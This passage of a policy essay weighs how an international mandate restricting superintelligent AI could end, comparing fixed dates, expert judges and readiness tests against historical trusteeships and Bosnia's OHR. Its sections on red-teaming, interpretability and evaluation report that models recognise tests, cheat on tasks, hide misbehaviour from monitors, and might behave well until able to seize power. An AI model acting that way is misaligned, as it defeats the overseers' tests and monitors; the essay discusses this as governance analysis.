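- International agreements decay, as the START treaties and the Iran deal did.
- Inspectors might find only 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.
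- Chips and algorithms keep improving, so dangerous AI may eventually need only a university's computers, which are much easier to hide than a giant data centre.

Both sides accept the last point but respond differently. MIRI would restrict research on algorithms, while Plan A's supporters would rather finish before the problem becomes urgent than impose controls that might look authoritarian. Neither side can assume that algorithms will improve steadily. MIRI's team cites an estimate that one invention, the transformer (the design behind today's language models), cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of progress at the usual threefold yearly improvement.

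The lognormal example can show what the two sides are betting on. Suppose that the agreement has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each year and that a collapse before researchers solve alignment counts as failure.

| Case | Chance that the solution comes first |
|---|---|
| Median of 10 years, 5% yearly chance of collapse | 55% |
| Median of 10 years, 2% yearly chance of collapse | 74% |
| Median of 3 years, 5% yearly chance of collapse | 79% |

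MIRI's approach depends on something like the second row, an agreement that lasts. Plan A is closer to the third, because it uses very capable AIs to speed up the research. If the chance that those AIs could cause a catastrophe were above about 30 percent, the third row would be worse than the first, since 0.79 × 0.70 is about 0.55. People who are confident in an agreement with China but afraid of human-level AIs should therefore lean towards MIRI's plan, and people with the opposite views should lean towards Plan A.

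Alexander's reasons support working quickly, but not a charter that lapses automatically in year 20. A lapse would cause the collapse he fears, on a known day, whether or not the research had finished.

### When is a date better than a judge?

Suppose the drafters choose between a date that nobody can change and a judge who ends the restrictions as soon as alignment appears to be solved. The time needed to solve alignment follows the original lognormal distribution. Each year of needless restriction is a loss of one unit, and a premature exit is a loss of *L* units. The judge is always prompt but sometimes wrongly declares success.

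The best fixed date is the point at which extending the mandate by another year would no longer be worthwhile. An extra year helps only if researchers solve alignment during that year, and it is wasted if they have already solved it.

| *L*, the cost of a premature exit | Best fixed date | Chance that it comes too early | Judge's error rate at which the date does equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Year 28 | 19% | 35% |
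| 999 | Year 79 | 4% | 10% |
| 9,999 | Year 181 | 0.8% | 2.4% |

When *L* is 999, the best date typically keeps the restrictions for 69 years after the danger has passed. A judge does better unless the chance of the judge wrongly ending the restrictions is more than one in ten. Dates do badly here because the distribution is so wide, and they would be much more competitive if it were narrower. The last column falls as the stakes rise, so people who consider a premature exit almost infinitely bad should be the least willing to trust a fallible judge. They might prefer a date centuries away, which restrained states would regard as permanent.

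The table leaves out the risk that a mandate holder entrenches itself during the extra years. A fixed date is more attractive when the judge gains from staying, when the restrained states won't accept the mandate without one, or when the people in charge would otherwise postpone the decision forever. A rule that responds to evidence is more attractive when nobody knows the initial risk and research keeps revealing more about it. If thirty years of research gave the judge no evidence about whether the methods would work on a superintelligence, the rule would have no advantage over a fixed date.

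## Can "alignment is solved" be made into a condition that others can check?

The states under a mandate need to see the judge's evidence, because they have little reason to accept a finding they can't check. "Alignment is solved" doesn't specify what to examine, so the drafters would have to replace it with a test.

### Finke's four criteria

Finke compares relaxation conditions on four criteria:

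- **Accuracy:** how well the condition tracks whether people have adequately addressed the risks, even when companies try to satisfy it by any means and opponents of AI try to block it.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition holds, from evidence that all the signatories trust.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** how far a state can still act on its own assessment, including by leaving.
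- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier agreements.

He then grades seven types of condition.

| Type of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
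| Creation of a global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A condition to be written later | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, so most versions of "alignment is solved" belong in that row. (For an agreement with no condition, Finke grades precedent medium in the table but low in his text.)

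No type gets a high grade for both accuracy and verifiability, so the choice depends on how much each criterion matters. Suppose low, medium and high grades are worth 0, 1 and 2 points. If all four criteria count equally, the fixed time limit wins with 5 points and preparedness gets 4. Finke ranks accuracy first, then sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. He gives no numerical weights, but with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in that order, preparedness wins 13 to 9.

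An AI-enforced mandate calls for a different ranking. Finke puts sovereignty second because his signatories can break the agreement if they feel trapped. States that can't escape the enforcer depend much more on being able to check the evidence. If verifiability and sovereignty swap ranks, preparedness still scores 13 points, but the absence of incidents scores 12. That one-point gap is uncomfortably small, because years without incidents under a halt reveal so little.

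### Why accuracy and verifiability pull apart

The danger lies in how future systems will behave, but people can check only present ones. Drafters therefore have to choose a measurable proxy for safety, such as a test score. Once permission to build superintelligence depends on that score, developers will work to raise it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites an experiment in which stronger optimisation of a proxy first improved performance on the real goal and then made it worse.

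Großmann also doubts that "aligned" has a fixed meaning. A system could be aligned with people's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values, and these often conflict. Values also change, partly because of AI, so a system might meet the standard by shifting what people want. He criticises MIRI for treating alignment as a problem researchers can solve once, after which development can safely resume. If he is right, an honest judge applying version B of the example charter would never end the mandate.

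But a mandate needs much less than agreement on human values. Its test could be whether developers can build superintelligence without causing an irreversible catastrophe, which people with very different values could accept. Großmann concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. He also argues that the target should be fixed in advance, because otherwise people can call almost any bad outcome misalignment afterwards. For a charter, this means stating the test before anyone knows which company will pass it.

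### Expert consensus

The simplest test is to ask experts, through a survey or a standing council. Finke considers having the council estimate the probability of catastrophe over, say, the next 25 years, with and without the restrictions. The restrictions would end once they no longer made much difference to that probability. (Finke writes that they would end if the risk is substantially lower with the agreement in place, but this is presumably a slip.) He also considers having the council judge whether researchers have solved a list of specific technical problems, like the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. Outsiders could check solutions more easily than a forecast, but the drafters would have to know in advance which problems matter.

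Whoever appoints the council can choose members for their views, and companies can fund researchers who are likely to approve. Governments may also disagree with an honest council, since a government might care more about unemployment than about rogue AI, or accept more risk than the experts would.

A consensus shows what experts believe, but they may all be making the same mistake. At present, they can also read the same evidence in opposite ways. The LessWrong review *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* suggests that some of the "better aligned" behaviour OpenAI sees as good news in its model may be a warning sign. Finke expects a survey of American and Chinese experts today would produce many contradictory answers. He thinks their views will converge as the risks become more apparent, but a successful halt would keep many of those risks from becoming apparent.

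### Formal guarantees

A mathematical proof would be much easier to check than an opinion. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) describes one proposed design with three parts: a model of the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that model. Under one research agenda that Finke discusses, developers would extract the algorithms hidden in a neural network and prove that they meet safety requirements. A relaxation condition could require such proofs for a class of AI systems that could deliver much of the economic benefit of unrestricted ones.

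A developer could game this by writing a weak specification or leaving something out of the world model. Suppose a company proves that its AI can never send data out of a building, but its world model includes only the network cables. The proof would be valid even if the AI could persuade a guard to carry a disk out. The judges would therefore have to spend most of their time on the assumptions, which a computer can't check.

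Even a valid proof that an AI is aligned may stop applying once the AI or its environment changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no algorithm can decide in general whether a property that holds today will still hold after an AI modifies itself. In the comments on Althaus's post, jimrandomh argued that an AI like Goertzel's nanny can drift even if it never modifies itself, because the world changes around the definitions it uses. *Pandora's Toolbox* cites a result that two systems that are secure separately can be insecure when connected.

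Großmann reports a more general limit. For the most expressive kinds of AI system, no procedure can always decide whether a system meets a given alignment property on every possible input. For simpler networks the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that solves all large cases quickly. These worst-case results rule out a universal alignment checker, but a developer could still design a particular system to be provable and give the judges the proof. The charter should therefore put the burden of proof on the developer. However, many developers consider provably safe AI intractable, and if they are right, this condition would make the restrictions permanent.

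### Surviving a fixed amount of red-teaming

A charter could require an AI above some level of capability to withstand a set number of hours of attempts by red-teamers, people who try to make a system misbehave. Without the capability requirement, a system that refuses every request would pass.

Finke describes a trial of this kind in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model. They succeeded in many cases, but nobody found an approach that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people found such an approach within five days. The defence would still have met a condition that required only the first trial.

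According to a UK government announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time the institute's testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. The testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tested. A condition that required safeguards to hold for a fixed number of hours would soon be out of date, because a 40-fold improvement could easily satisfy a threshold set for the previous generation.

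Companies could game the test by training against known attacks or by lobbying for inexperienced testers. Even an honest pass has limited value. If 10,000 independent attacks all fail, the testers can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about 3 in 10,000 similar attacks would succeed. At a million attacks a day, that still allows up to about 300 successes. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should treat a safety claim as a conjecture that must survive severe tests, and that the 0.1 percent of cases where a system fails are more informative than its score of 99.9 percent.

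The arithmetic also assumes that failures happen at random. This is reasonable for misuse, where an attacker stumbles on the right wording. But an AI that wanted to seize power would have reason to behave well in every test and fail only when failing would help it.

### Interpretability thresholds

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a network, so their methods might catch an AI that behaves well for the wrong reasons. In one approach, they try to list all the distinct concepts, or "features", that contribute to a model's outputs. The condition might then be that people can explain a capable model's outputs with a complete list of features they can understand.

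Finke notes that nobody has agreed on a precise version of the condition. The drafters would have to set a threshold, perhaps requiring that the features account for 99 percent of the model's behaviour on a standard set of inputs. A developer could reach 99 percent by picking easy inputs or by giving reassuring labels to features it only half understands. It could also train the model until its internals showed no signs of a problem. Großmann cites evidence that training against a monitor that checks a model's written reasoning can teach the model to conceal its misbehaviour, and training against monitors that check its features could have the same effect.

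The remaining 1 percent might contain what the judges were looking for, because a plan to deceive them would rarely be active and would therefore account for very little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

### A period without incidents

The judges could instead count harmful events and relax the restrictions after, say, five quiet years. The AI Risk Repository, a public database, lists 370 incidents for 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But supporters of the restrictions could stage an incident, and companies that want them lifted could hide one. It is also often unclear whether the AI, its user or its manufacturer was responsible.

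Harm is a poor measure of alignment because, as Großmann points out, an aligned system can cause harm by accident and a misaligned one may never get the chance to. A better measure would count unauthorised actions, whether or not they caused harm. In 2026 the evaluation group METR classed a hacking attack involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a misalignment incident because AI agents recognised that the attack went beyond what people intended and carried on.

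A count of this kind could give judges a good reason to keep the restrictions but not to lift them, because it would include only systems that the mandate already allowed.

### Judging systems that the mandate forbids

The other candidates have the same problem. The judges want to know whether superintelligence would be safe, but the mandate exists to stop anyone from building it, so they have to extrapolate from weaker systems. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that much harder alignment problems will probably appear only in systems so capable that humanity couldn't recover from a failure.

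Suppose the judges are considering two hypotheses about an alignment method. Either it works for AI of any strength, or it stops working at a strength just above the cap. Both hypotheses predict success in every experiment the mandate allows, so if the judges begin with even odds, they will still have even odds after a thousand successful experiments.

Evaluators would learn more if the method gradually became less reliable as systems approached the cap, since they could follow the trend. A good theory of why the method works would also help. But if an AI behaves well only until it is strong enough to succeed at behaving badly, there may be no trend to follow.

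Raising the cap in small steps would shorten each extrapolation. The judges could test the new systems after every step and lower the cap if something went wrong. This works as long as they can recover from any failure. If each of ten steps had a 2 percent chance of an unrecoverable failure, the chance of at least one would be about 18 percent.

The mandate forbids the most informative experiments until the cap rises, so it faces the same objection as Goertzel's plan, that a ban on research can keep the condition for ending it from being met.

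Barnett and Scher suggest exempting one highly secure and closely monitored project, perhaps an international one like the physics laboratory CERN. They also expect the list of permitted activities to grow as researchers understand AI better. They don't claim to know what the project should do first. In 2025 they wrote that the field lacked even a theoretical roadmap for solving the known safety problems with confidence.

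An exempt project would give the judges evidence about stronger systems, but it would create some of the danger the mandate is meant to prevent. Its evidence would also be harder for others to check. If only the project's staff can run the decisive experiments, the restrained states will have to trust the reported results unless inspectors can repeat the experiments inside the facility.

### How well can anyone measure alignment in late 2026?

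Companies already try to measure alignment and are fairly open about their progress. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes three methods: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to expose bad behaviour. OpenAI explains where each falls short.

The fixed tests have the best-documented weakness. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), two OpenAI researchers, note in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that hand-written test questions can be too narrow, unlike real use, or recognisable as tests. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations. Großmann cites an experiment in which models trained on texts about evaluation procedures then refused harmful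 requests more often on safety benchmarks, which suggests that knowing about tests can inflate scores.

This affects rules already in use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie decisions about releasing and safeguarding models to risk thresholds, and rely on evaluations to judge whether a model has reached a threshold. An exit condition based on a similar one would have the same weakness.

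Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks. The institute treats its counts as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the institute's Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) state that alignment is not solved and find that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

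Outsiders have only begun to check the companies' measurements. METR has reviewed Anthropic's assessment of its own models, and in November 2026 the research group Transluce agreed to place staff inside OpenAI for six weeks. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the staff will study how well the company's tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score in ways that the designers didn't intend).

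The nearest thing to a finding that "alignment is solved" would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, would require safety documentation before developers continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. The company would like this documentation to be a full safety case, but calls that goal an "aspirational north star". One difficulty is that each new level of capability brings unprecedented complexity.

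Today's methods are therefore much better at finding misalignment than at ruling it out. A judge applying version B this year could conclude with some confidence that the condition had not been met, but would have no accepted way to establish that it had.

### How often would reviewers be wrong?

Suppose that reviewers eventually have a decent test and apply it honestly. It passes 90 percent of the alignment methods that would work on superintelligence and 10 percent of those that would fail. If 30 percent of the proposed methods work, the chance that a method which passes really works is

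(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.27 / 0.34,

or about 79 percent. The test is right nine times out of ten, but one in five approved methods would fail. If only 5 percent of proposed methods work, the figure falls to 32 percent, and most approvals are mistakes. Reviewers therefore need some idea of how hard the problem is before they can interpret a pass.

The earlier calculation assumed that ending the mandate too early was 999 times as bad as wasting a year, so the judge should end it only when the chance of danger is below one in a thousand. If 30 percent of methods work, reviewers could meet that standard with a single test only if it passed fewer than about one in 2,600 of the methods that don't work.

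Repeated reviews can make matters worse. Suppose a failing method comes up for review every year, with an independent 10 percent chance of passing by mistake. The chance that it passes at least once in ten years is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

If the charter ends the restrictions the first time a method passes review, a method that doesn't work will probably end them within a decade. Companies could make this happen sooner by submitting ten different ineffective methods in the same year. A mistaken pass may be irreversible, whereas a failed review delays the end of the restrictions by only a year.

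The remedy is to have reviewers consider the whole record. A method that has failed nine reviews and passed one is almost certainly bad, even though a rule that requires only one pass would approve it. A simpler rule would require two passes in a row. That would cut a failing method's chance of approval over ten years from 65 percent to 8 percent and delay a working method by only about 1.2 years on average.

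All of this assumes that the reviewers' errors are independent from year to year. They wouldn't be if a method passed because its AI could recognise the test, since it would probably recognise next year's test too. In the extreme case, where every review of a method gives the same result, a failing method's chance of passing at least once in ten years stays at 10 percent. But passes after the first then add no information, so a method that has passed ten times is still only 79 percent likely to work.

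A mixture of shared and independent errors is more realistic. Suppose one in 20 failing methods passes every review, and reviewers independently pass the others by mistake often enough to keep the overall error rate at 10 percent.

| Passes in a row | Chance that the method works, if errors are independent | Chance that it works, if 1 in 20 failing methods fools every review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 79% |
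| 2 | 97% | 87% |
| 4 | 99.96% | 85% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 75% |

In the last column, confidence peaks after two passes and then declines, because a long perfect record is slightly suspicious. Reviewers wrongly reject a working method one time in ten, so a working method would probably fail at least one of ten reviews, while a method that fools the test would pass them all. Repeating the test would never bring these reviewers' chance of being wrong anywhere near one in a thousand. They would do better to add a different kind of test, such as examining the model's internals, as long as whatever fools the first test doesn't also fool the second.

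## What happens when exit waits until successor institutions are judged ready?

Version C of the example charter ends the mandate once successor institutions are ready to govern AI. Governments have made similar judgments before. During the twentieth century, several ran foreign territories under authority that was supposed to be temporary. Some promised to leave when local institutions were ready, others set a date, and a few switched from one rule to the other. The outcomes to establish in each case are whether the holder left and whether the government it left behind lasted.

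### The Philippines: 18 years of a condition, then a date

The United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and fought a war against Filipinos who wanted independence. A 1902 law, excerpted by the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, ordered a census to report on the people's "capacity, fitness, and readiness" for popular government. In *An Act To declare the purpose of the people* (1916), better known as the Jones Act, the U.S. Congress promised to recognise Philippine independence "as soon as a stable government can be established therein", but only in the preamble. Congress didn't specify how stability would be tested or who would judge it, so the decision stayed with Congress.

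Filipinos soon ran most of the government. According to Country Studies, Americans held 2,623 of about 9,000 official posts in 1913 and 614 of nearly 14,000 in 1921. In December 1920 President Woodrow Wilson told Congress that the islands had met the condition and that the United States should keep its promise. Congress, which his opponents controlled, did nothing. His successor, Warren Harding, sent a mission to the islands. It reported in 1921 that independence would be premature, although the Philippines had hardly changed since Wilson's message.

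The Tydings-McDuffie Act of 1934 replaced the Jones Act's condition, a stable government, with a timetable. Filipinos would write a constitution, govern themselves in most domestic matters for ten years, and become independent on the following 4 July. The new government took office in November 1935, which set independence for 1946. Japan then invaded and occupied the islands for about three years, and the fighting destroyed much of Manila. A judge applying the Jones Act in 1946 could easily have found that the government was not yet stable, but the United States granted independence on the scheduled date.

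Congress set the date under pressure from American farmers, who wanted protection from Philippine sugar and coconut oil during the Depression, and from unions, which wanted to keep out Filipino workers, rather than because it had found Filipinos ready. The United States also kept military bases in the islands until 1992. The Philippines has remained independent, although Ferdinand Marcos declared martial law in 1972 and held power until 1986. The fixed date worked well here, but it followed more than thirty years of institution-building and allowed ten years to practice self-government before independence.

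### Iraq and South West Africa under the League of Nations

After the First World War, the League of Nations gave the victors "mandates" over former German and Ottoman territories. Under Article 22 of the League's Covenant, the powers that took over the Ottoman lands were to advise and assist them "until such time as they are able to stand alone". The League's Council decided when a territory had reached that point, with advice from a commission of experts.

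Britain held the mandate for Iraq from 1920. In 1927 it offered to support Iraq's admission to the League of Nations in 1932, provided that all went well. Two years later it dropped that condition, which in effect left a fixed date. The League's experts did not set out the requirements for independence until 1931. These included a settled government, public order, adequate finances and fair courts. The experts doubted that Iraq's minorities would be safe, but they had no power to visit the country and relied heavily on British reports. The British high commissioner told them that Britain would bear the moral responsibility if Iraq proved unworthy. Iraq joined the League in October 1932.

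Britain wanted to cut its costs in Iraq, and a treaty let it keep its air bases there after the mandate ended. Ten months later, Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian villagers in the north. Army officers carried out a coup in 1936, and in 1941 Britain invaded to remove a government friendly to Germany. A readiness condition therefore offers little protection against premature exit when the mandate holder wants to leave and supplies most of the evidence used to judge readiness.

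South Africa held neighbouring South West Africa, a former German colony, under a mandate that let it govern the territory as part of its own and included no test for independence. The UN General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the International Court of Justice advised in 1971 that South Africa's presence was illegal. The court had no way to enforce its opinion, and South Africa stayed until 1990, when the territory became independent as Namibia.

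### Somaliland's ten years

The United Nations replaced most of the remaining mandates with trusteeships. Under Article 76 of its Charter, the governing powers were to promote development towards "self-government or independence", as suited each territory. Only one of the eleven trust territories began with an end date.

Italy had ruled Italian Somaliland as a colony, and many Somalis opposed Italy's return after the Second World War. As part of a compromise, the UN General Assembly resolved in 1949 that the territory would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved the trusteeship agreement, and it posted a three-nation advisory council in Mogadishu. Italy held elections for a legislature in 1956 and handed over most internal government to Somali ministers. Somalia became independent on 1 July 1960, five months ahead of schedule, with the Assembly's approval.

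Measured from the Assembly's or Security Council's approval of each agreement, Somaliland's trusteeship was the shortest of the eleven, at just under ten years. The median for the other ten was about 15 years, and the last, Palau, left American administration after 47. But Somaliland's later start may explain most of the difference. Its trusteeship began about four years after most of the others, and eight of the eleven territories had left trusteeship by the end of 1962, when colonial rule was ending across Africa.

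Experts were also bad at predicting readiness. In 1954 most members of a UN mission to Tanganyika, a British trust territory, thought it could govern itself in 20 to 25 years. Britain objected even to that timetable. Tanganyika became independent in 1961, and the state has lasted as part of Tanzania.

Italy left Somalia on time, but Somalia's institutions did not last. In 1967 its president lost an election and stepped down peacefully, but the army seized power in 1969, and the state collapsed in 1991. It would be hard to blame the ten-year limit for this, because Somalia had also united with British Somaliland at independence, fought a disastrous war with Ethiopia in 1977–78 and lived under a dictator for 21 years. Belgium's trust territory of Ruanda-Urundi had no fixed end date, and its successor states, Rwanda and Burundi, both later suffered mass killings.

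### Bosnia's five objectives and two conditions

Bosnia and Herzegovina is the clearest case of a readiness condition that has kept an emergency authority in place. The Dayton Agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, created an international High Representative to oversee the civilian side of the peace. The Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations, chooses the High Representative. In 1997 it gave the office the "Bonn powers", which, according to Security Council Report's *Bosnia and Herzegovina* (2026), include making binding decisions and removing elected officials. In 2004, High Representative Paddy Ashdown removed about 60 Bosnian Serb officials in a single day.

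The council's steering board once planned to close the office on a date, June 2007. It postponed this by a year, and in February 2008 it replaced the date with a list known as "5+2". The five objectives were:

- a settlement of which level of government owns state property;
- a similar settlement for military property;
- completion of an arbitration award for the disputed district of Brčko;
- sustainable state finances;
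- an entrenched rule of law.

The two further conditions were that Bosnia sign an association agreement with the European Union, which it did in June 2008, and that the steering board assess the situation positively. The second condition lets the board keep the office open even if Bosnia completes everything else on the list.

Eighteen years later, the property question is still unresolved. The Office of the High Representative's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026) describes a comprehensive settlement as "highly unlikely" in the short to medium term. Brčko is doing fairly well, but the state's institutions ran on temporary financing for most of 2025. The October 2026 report to the UN found no progress on any part of the list, according to Glas Slavonije's *Vijeće sigurnosti UN-a produžilo mandat EUFOR-u, većina poduprla OHR* (2026).

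The rule-of-law objective has also grown. In 2008 the steering board said two national strategies and a law on aliens and asylum would demonstrate it, and Bosnia adopted all three that year. In 2026 OHR, reporting on the same objective, noted that Bosnia had not adopted new laws on courts and on the body that appoints judges. Those laws may well matter more than the original three measures, but people trying to end the supervision can reasonably complain that the requirements have changed.

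Many of the obstacles come from politicians who can block the remaining steps. A property settlement needs a law from the state parliament, where one group's delegates can stop the upper house from meeting by staying away. The leaders of Republika Srpska, the mainly Serb half of the country, want the office closed but reject the court rulings that a settlement would have to be based on. In October their government told the UN that the office had written the 5+2 list itself, and that the list had no legal basis and could not be fulfilled (RTRS, *Влада Српске*, 2026). Politicians who see the office as protection against secession also have little reason to complete the steps quickly.

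Supervision may itself delay a country's readiness. *The Legacy of Christian Schmidt* (2026), from the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, argues that some Bosnian politicians have come to rely on outside arbitration while publicly calling for constitutional statehood. A politician who expects the High Representative to impose a solution can avoid an unpopular compromise. Governments under an AI mandate could similarly put off hard negotiations over successor institutions because the enforcer is keeping them safe.

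In 2021 Russia and China tried to bring back a fixed end date by proposing that the UN Security Council support the new High Representative, Christian Schmidt, for one year and then close the office. The proposal failed because the other 13 members abstained. Security Council Report's *November 2024 Monthly Forecast* (2024) records that Britain, France and the United States objected because the draft set a deadline without mentioning the 5+2 list.

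Those allies now disagree about who should replace Schmidt, who stepped down on 1 July 2026, reportedly in part because of American pressure. The United States wants a successor with a more limited mandate, while European governments want one who will push Bosnia towards EU membership, according to the Atlantic Council's *Bosnia's high representative succession dispute exposes a deeper transatlantic rift* (2026). The allies missed their 14 July deadline for choosing a successor. An American diplomat, Louis Crishock, is running the office with its full powers, and on 2 December he said consultations were continuing, according to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026). The board meant to judge Bosnia's readiness can't agree on who should lead the office, which continues by default.

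In October Christopher Geidt, a member of Britain's House of Lords, suggested appointing a last High Representative with one task and a clear deadline (Klix.ba, *Britanski lord predlaže kako zatvoriti OHR*, 2026). This would return to the approach of 2006, and the steering board could postpone the new deadline as it did the old one.

A long list is slow to complete even if no one deliberately obstructs it. If each of seven items had an independent 90 percent chance of being finished within ten years, the chance of finishing all seven would be 0.9⁷, or 48 percent. At 80 percent each, it would be 21 percent.

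But readiness conditions don't always make a mandate last too long. In Kosovo, an international representative with similar powers took office in 2008 and left in September 2012, after a board of supporting governments found that Kosovo had carried out a detailed settlement plan. Kosovo's government could meet most of the plan's requirements by passing laws, and it wanted the supervision to end. The board also ended supervision even though the government still didn't control the mainly Serb north. Drafters of an AI charter should therefore ask who can complete each condition, and whether anyone who can block it would gain from a longer mandate.

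### Afghanistan: from conditions to a date

In 2017 the Afghan government depended on American troops and money, though the United States wasn't administering the country. That August, President Trump announced that conditions on the ground would guide American strategy instead of "arbitrary timetables". In February 2020 his administration signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha to withdraw all foreign forces within 14 months. In return, the Taliban promised to keep terrorist groups from using Afghan territory and to start talks with other Afghans. The Afghan government was not a party to the agreement, and withdrawal didn't depend on whether it could survive alone.

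In early 2021 a study group set up by Congress recommended delaying the American exit from Afghanistan and tying it to progress in the peace talks. President Biden decided to leave anyway. He argued that the United States could not keep extending its stay in the hope of ideal conditions, and asked how anyone would recognize them. That was a reasonable question after almost twenty years. He set a deadline of 11 September and later brought it forward to 31 August. The Taliban entered Kabul on 15 August, two weeks before the last American soldiers flew out.

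The US government's watchdog for Afghan reconstruction concluded in 2022 that the decision to withdraw troops and contractors was the most important factor in the collapse of the Afghan army. Afghan forces had relied on American air support and on American contractors to maintain their own aircraft. Many soldiers and local officials made deals with the Taliban once they expected the Americans to leave. The army had looked stronger than it was because people had mostly seen it fight with American help.

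### Leaving and lasting

| Case | Rule for ending it | Judge | Did the holder leave? | Did what it left behind last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, Jones Act | Stable government | US Congress | Not in 18 years | No exit under this rule |
| Philippines, 1934 Act | Date after a ten-year transition | None needed | Yes, on time in 1946 | Yes, with a long dictatorship |
| Iraq | Able to stand alone | League Council | Yes, after 12 years, but kept air bases | Coup within four years |
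| Italian Somaliland | Ten years | None needed | Yes, five months early | Coup after nine years, collapse after 31 |
| Tanganyika | Suitable development | Britain, under UN supervision | Yes, after 15 years | Yes, within Tanzania |
| Bosnia | 5+2 list since 2008 | Steering board | Not after 18 years | No exit yet |
| Kosovo | Settlement plan carried out | Board of supporting governments | Yes, after four years | Yes, so far |
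| Afghanistan | Date from 2020 | None needed for the final date | Yes, in August 2021 | Collapsed before the exit was complete |

In these cases, a fixed date predicted when the holder would leave much better than it predicted whether the successor institutions would last. A deadline puts pressure on the holder, but other people have to build those institutions. When exit depended on readiness, it took anywhere from four years to more than 18, and the early exits were not always safe.

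Judging whether a successor is ready is difficult partly because it still has the mandate holder's help. Suppose a new international agency takes over some inspections under an AI mandate while the coalition's AI still detects most hidden training runs. The inspection record would look excellent but would be little evidence of the agency's own ability. The judges could instead stage secret runs and withhold the AI's alerts from the agency, while leaving the AI on in case of a real breakout. If the agency found all 20 staged runs, the judges could be 95 percent confident that it would miss fewer than about 14 percent of similar ones.

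This would be a better rehearsal than Afghanistan had, but it would test only the agency's technical skill. Member states might cooperate while they knew the enforcer was still watching, then stop once it was gone.

### How far do these cases carry over?

These cases are too few for a statistical comparison, and others might choose different ones. The reasons for choosing a rule also affected the results. Influential Americans already wanted to leave the Philippines when Congress set a date, so the United States might have left in the 1940s without one. The steering board dropped its date for Bosnia because Bosnian politics was going badly, and those problems would have made a successful exit difficult under any rule.

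Colonial powers also left in large part because they faced local resistance, a hostile majority in the General Assembly and voters who were tired of paying for troops. Even South Africa eventually gave up Namibia after decades of war and sanctions. An AI enforcer might need few soldiers and little money, and it could make resistance nearly impossible, so whoever controlled it would have fewer reasons to give up power than most of these governments had. I therefore expect overstaying under a readiness condition to be a more serious danger for an AI mandate than the historical record suggests.

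In December 1960 the UN General Assembly declared, with nine abstentions and no votes against, that inadequate preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence. Colonial rulers had often judged readiness in their own interest, and independent peoples were entitled to make their own mistakes. The holder of an emergency AI mandate would have the same conflict of interest. The right to make mistakes is a weaker argument for ending an AI mandate, because if a successor agency failed to stop someone from building a dangerous superintelligence, people everywhere could die, including those in countries that had voted to keep the mandate.

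## What goes wrong when the power holder judges its own exit?

A mandate holder that decides when its own authority ends breaks an old legal rule, found in the Roman emperor Justinian's code, that nobody should judge their own case. In 1610 an English court applied the rule to London's College of Physicians, which had fined and jailed Thomas Bonham for practising medicine without its licence. The college kept half of such fines, and the court held that it could not be both judge and party.

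*Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (Vermeule 2012) quotes Thomas Hobbes's two reasons for the rule that no one should judge their own case. The first is that people presumably act for their own benefit, so they judge badly when they have a stake. The second is that even if a judge with a stake happens to be fair, "no man can be obliged to trust him". A power holder could therefore assess the danger correctly and still fail to convince the states it restrains.

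### How much does a private interest delay the exit?

Let *V* be the public's gain if the restrictions end now, instead of at the next review, and the world stays safe. Let *L* be the loss if they end and it doesn't, and *s* the probability that it stays safe. Ending the restrictions is worthwhile if *sV* is greater than (1 − *s*)*L*, which means

*s* > *L* / (*V* + *L*).

This is the earlier rule for avoiding a premature exit, restated in terms of safety. Now suppose that the holder privately gains *b* by staying until the next review. This could be money, prestige or sole use of the best AI. It will leave only if

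*s* > (*L* + *b*) / (*V* + *L*).

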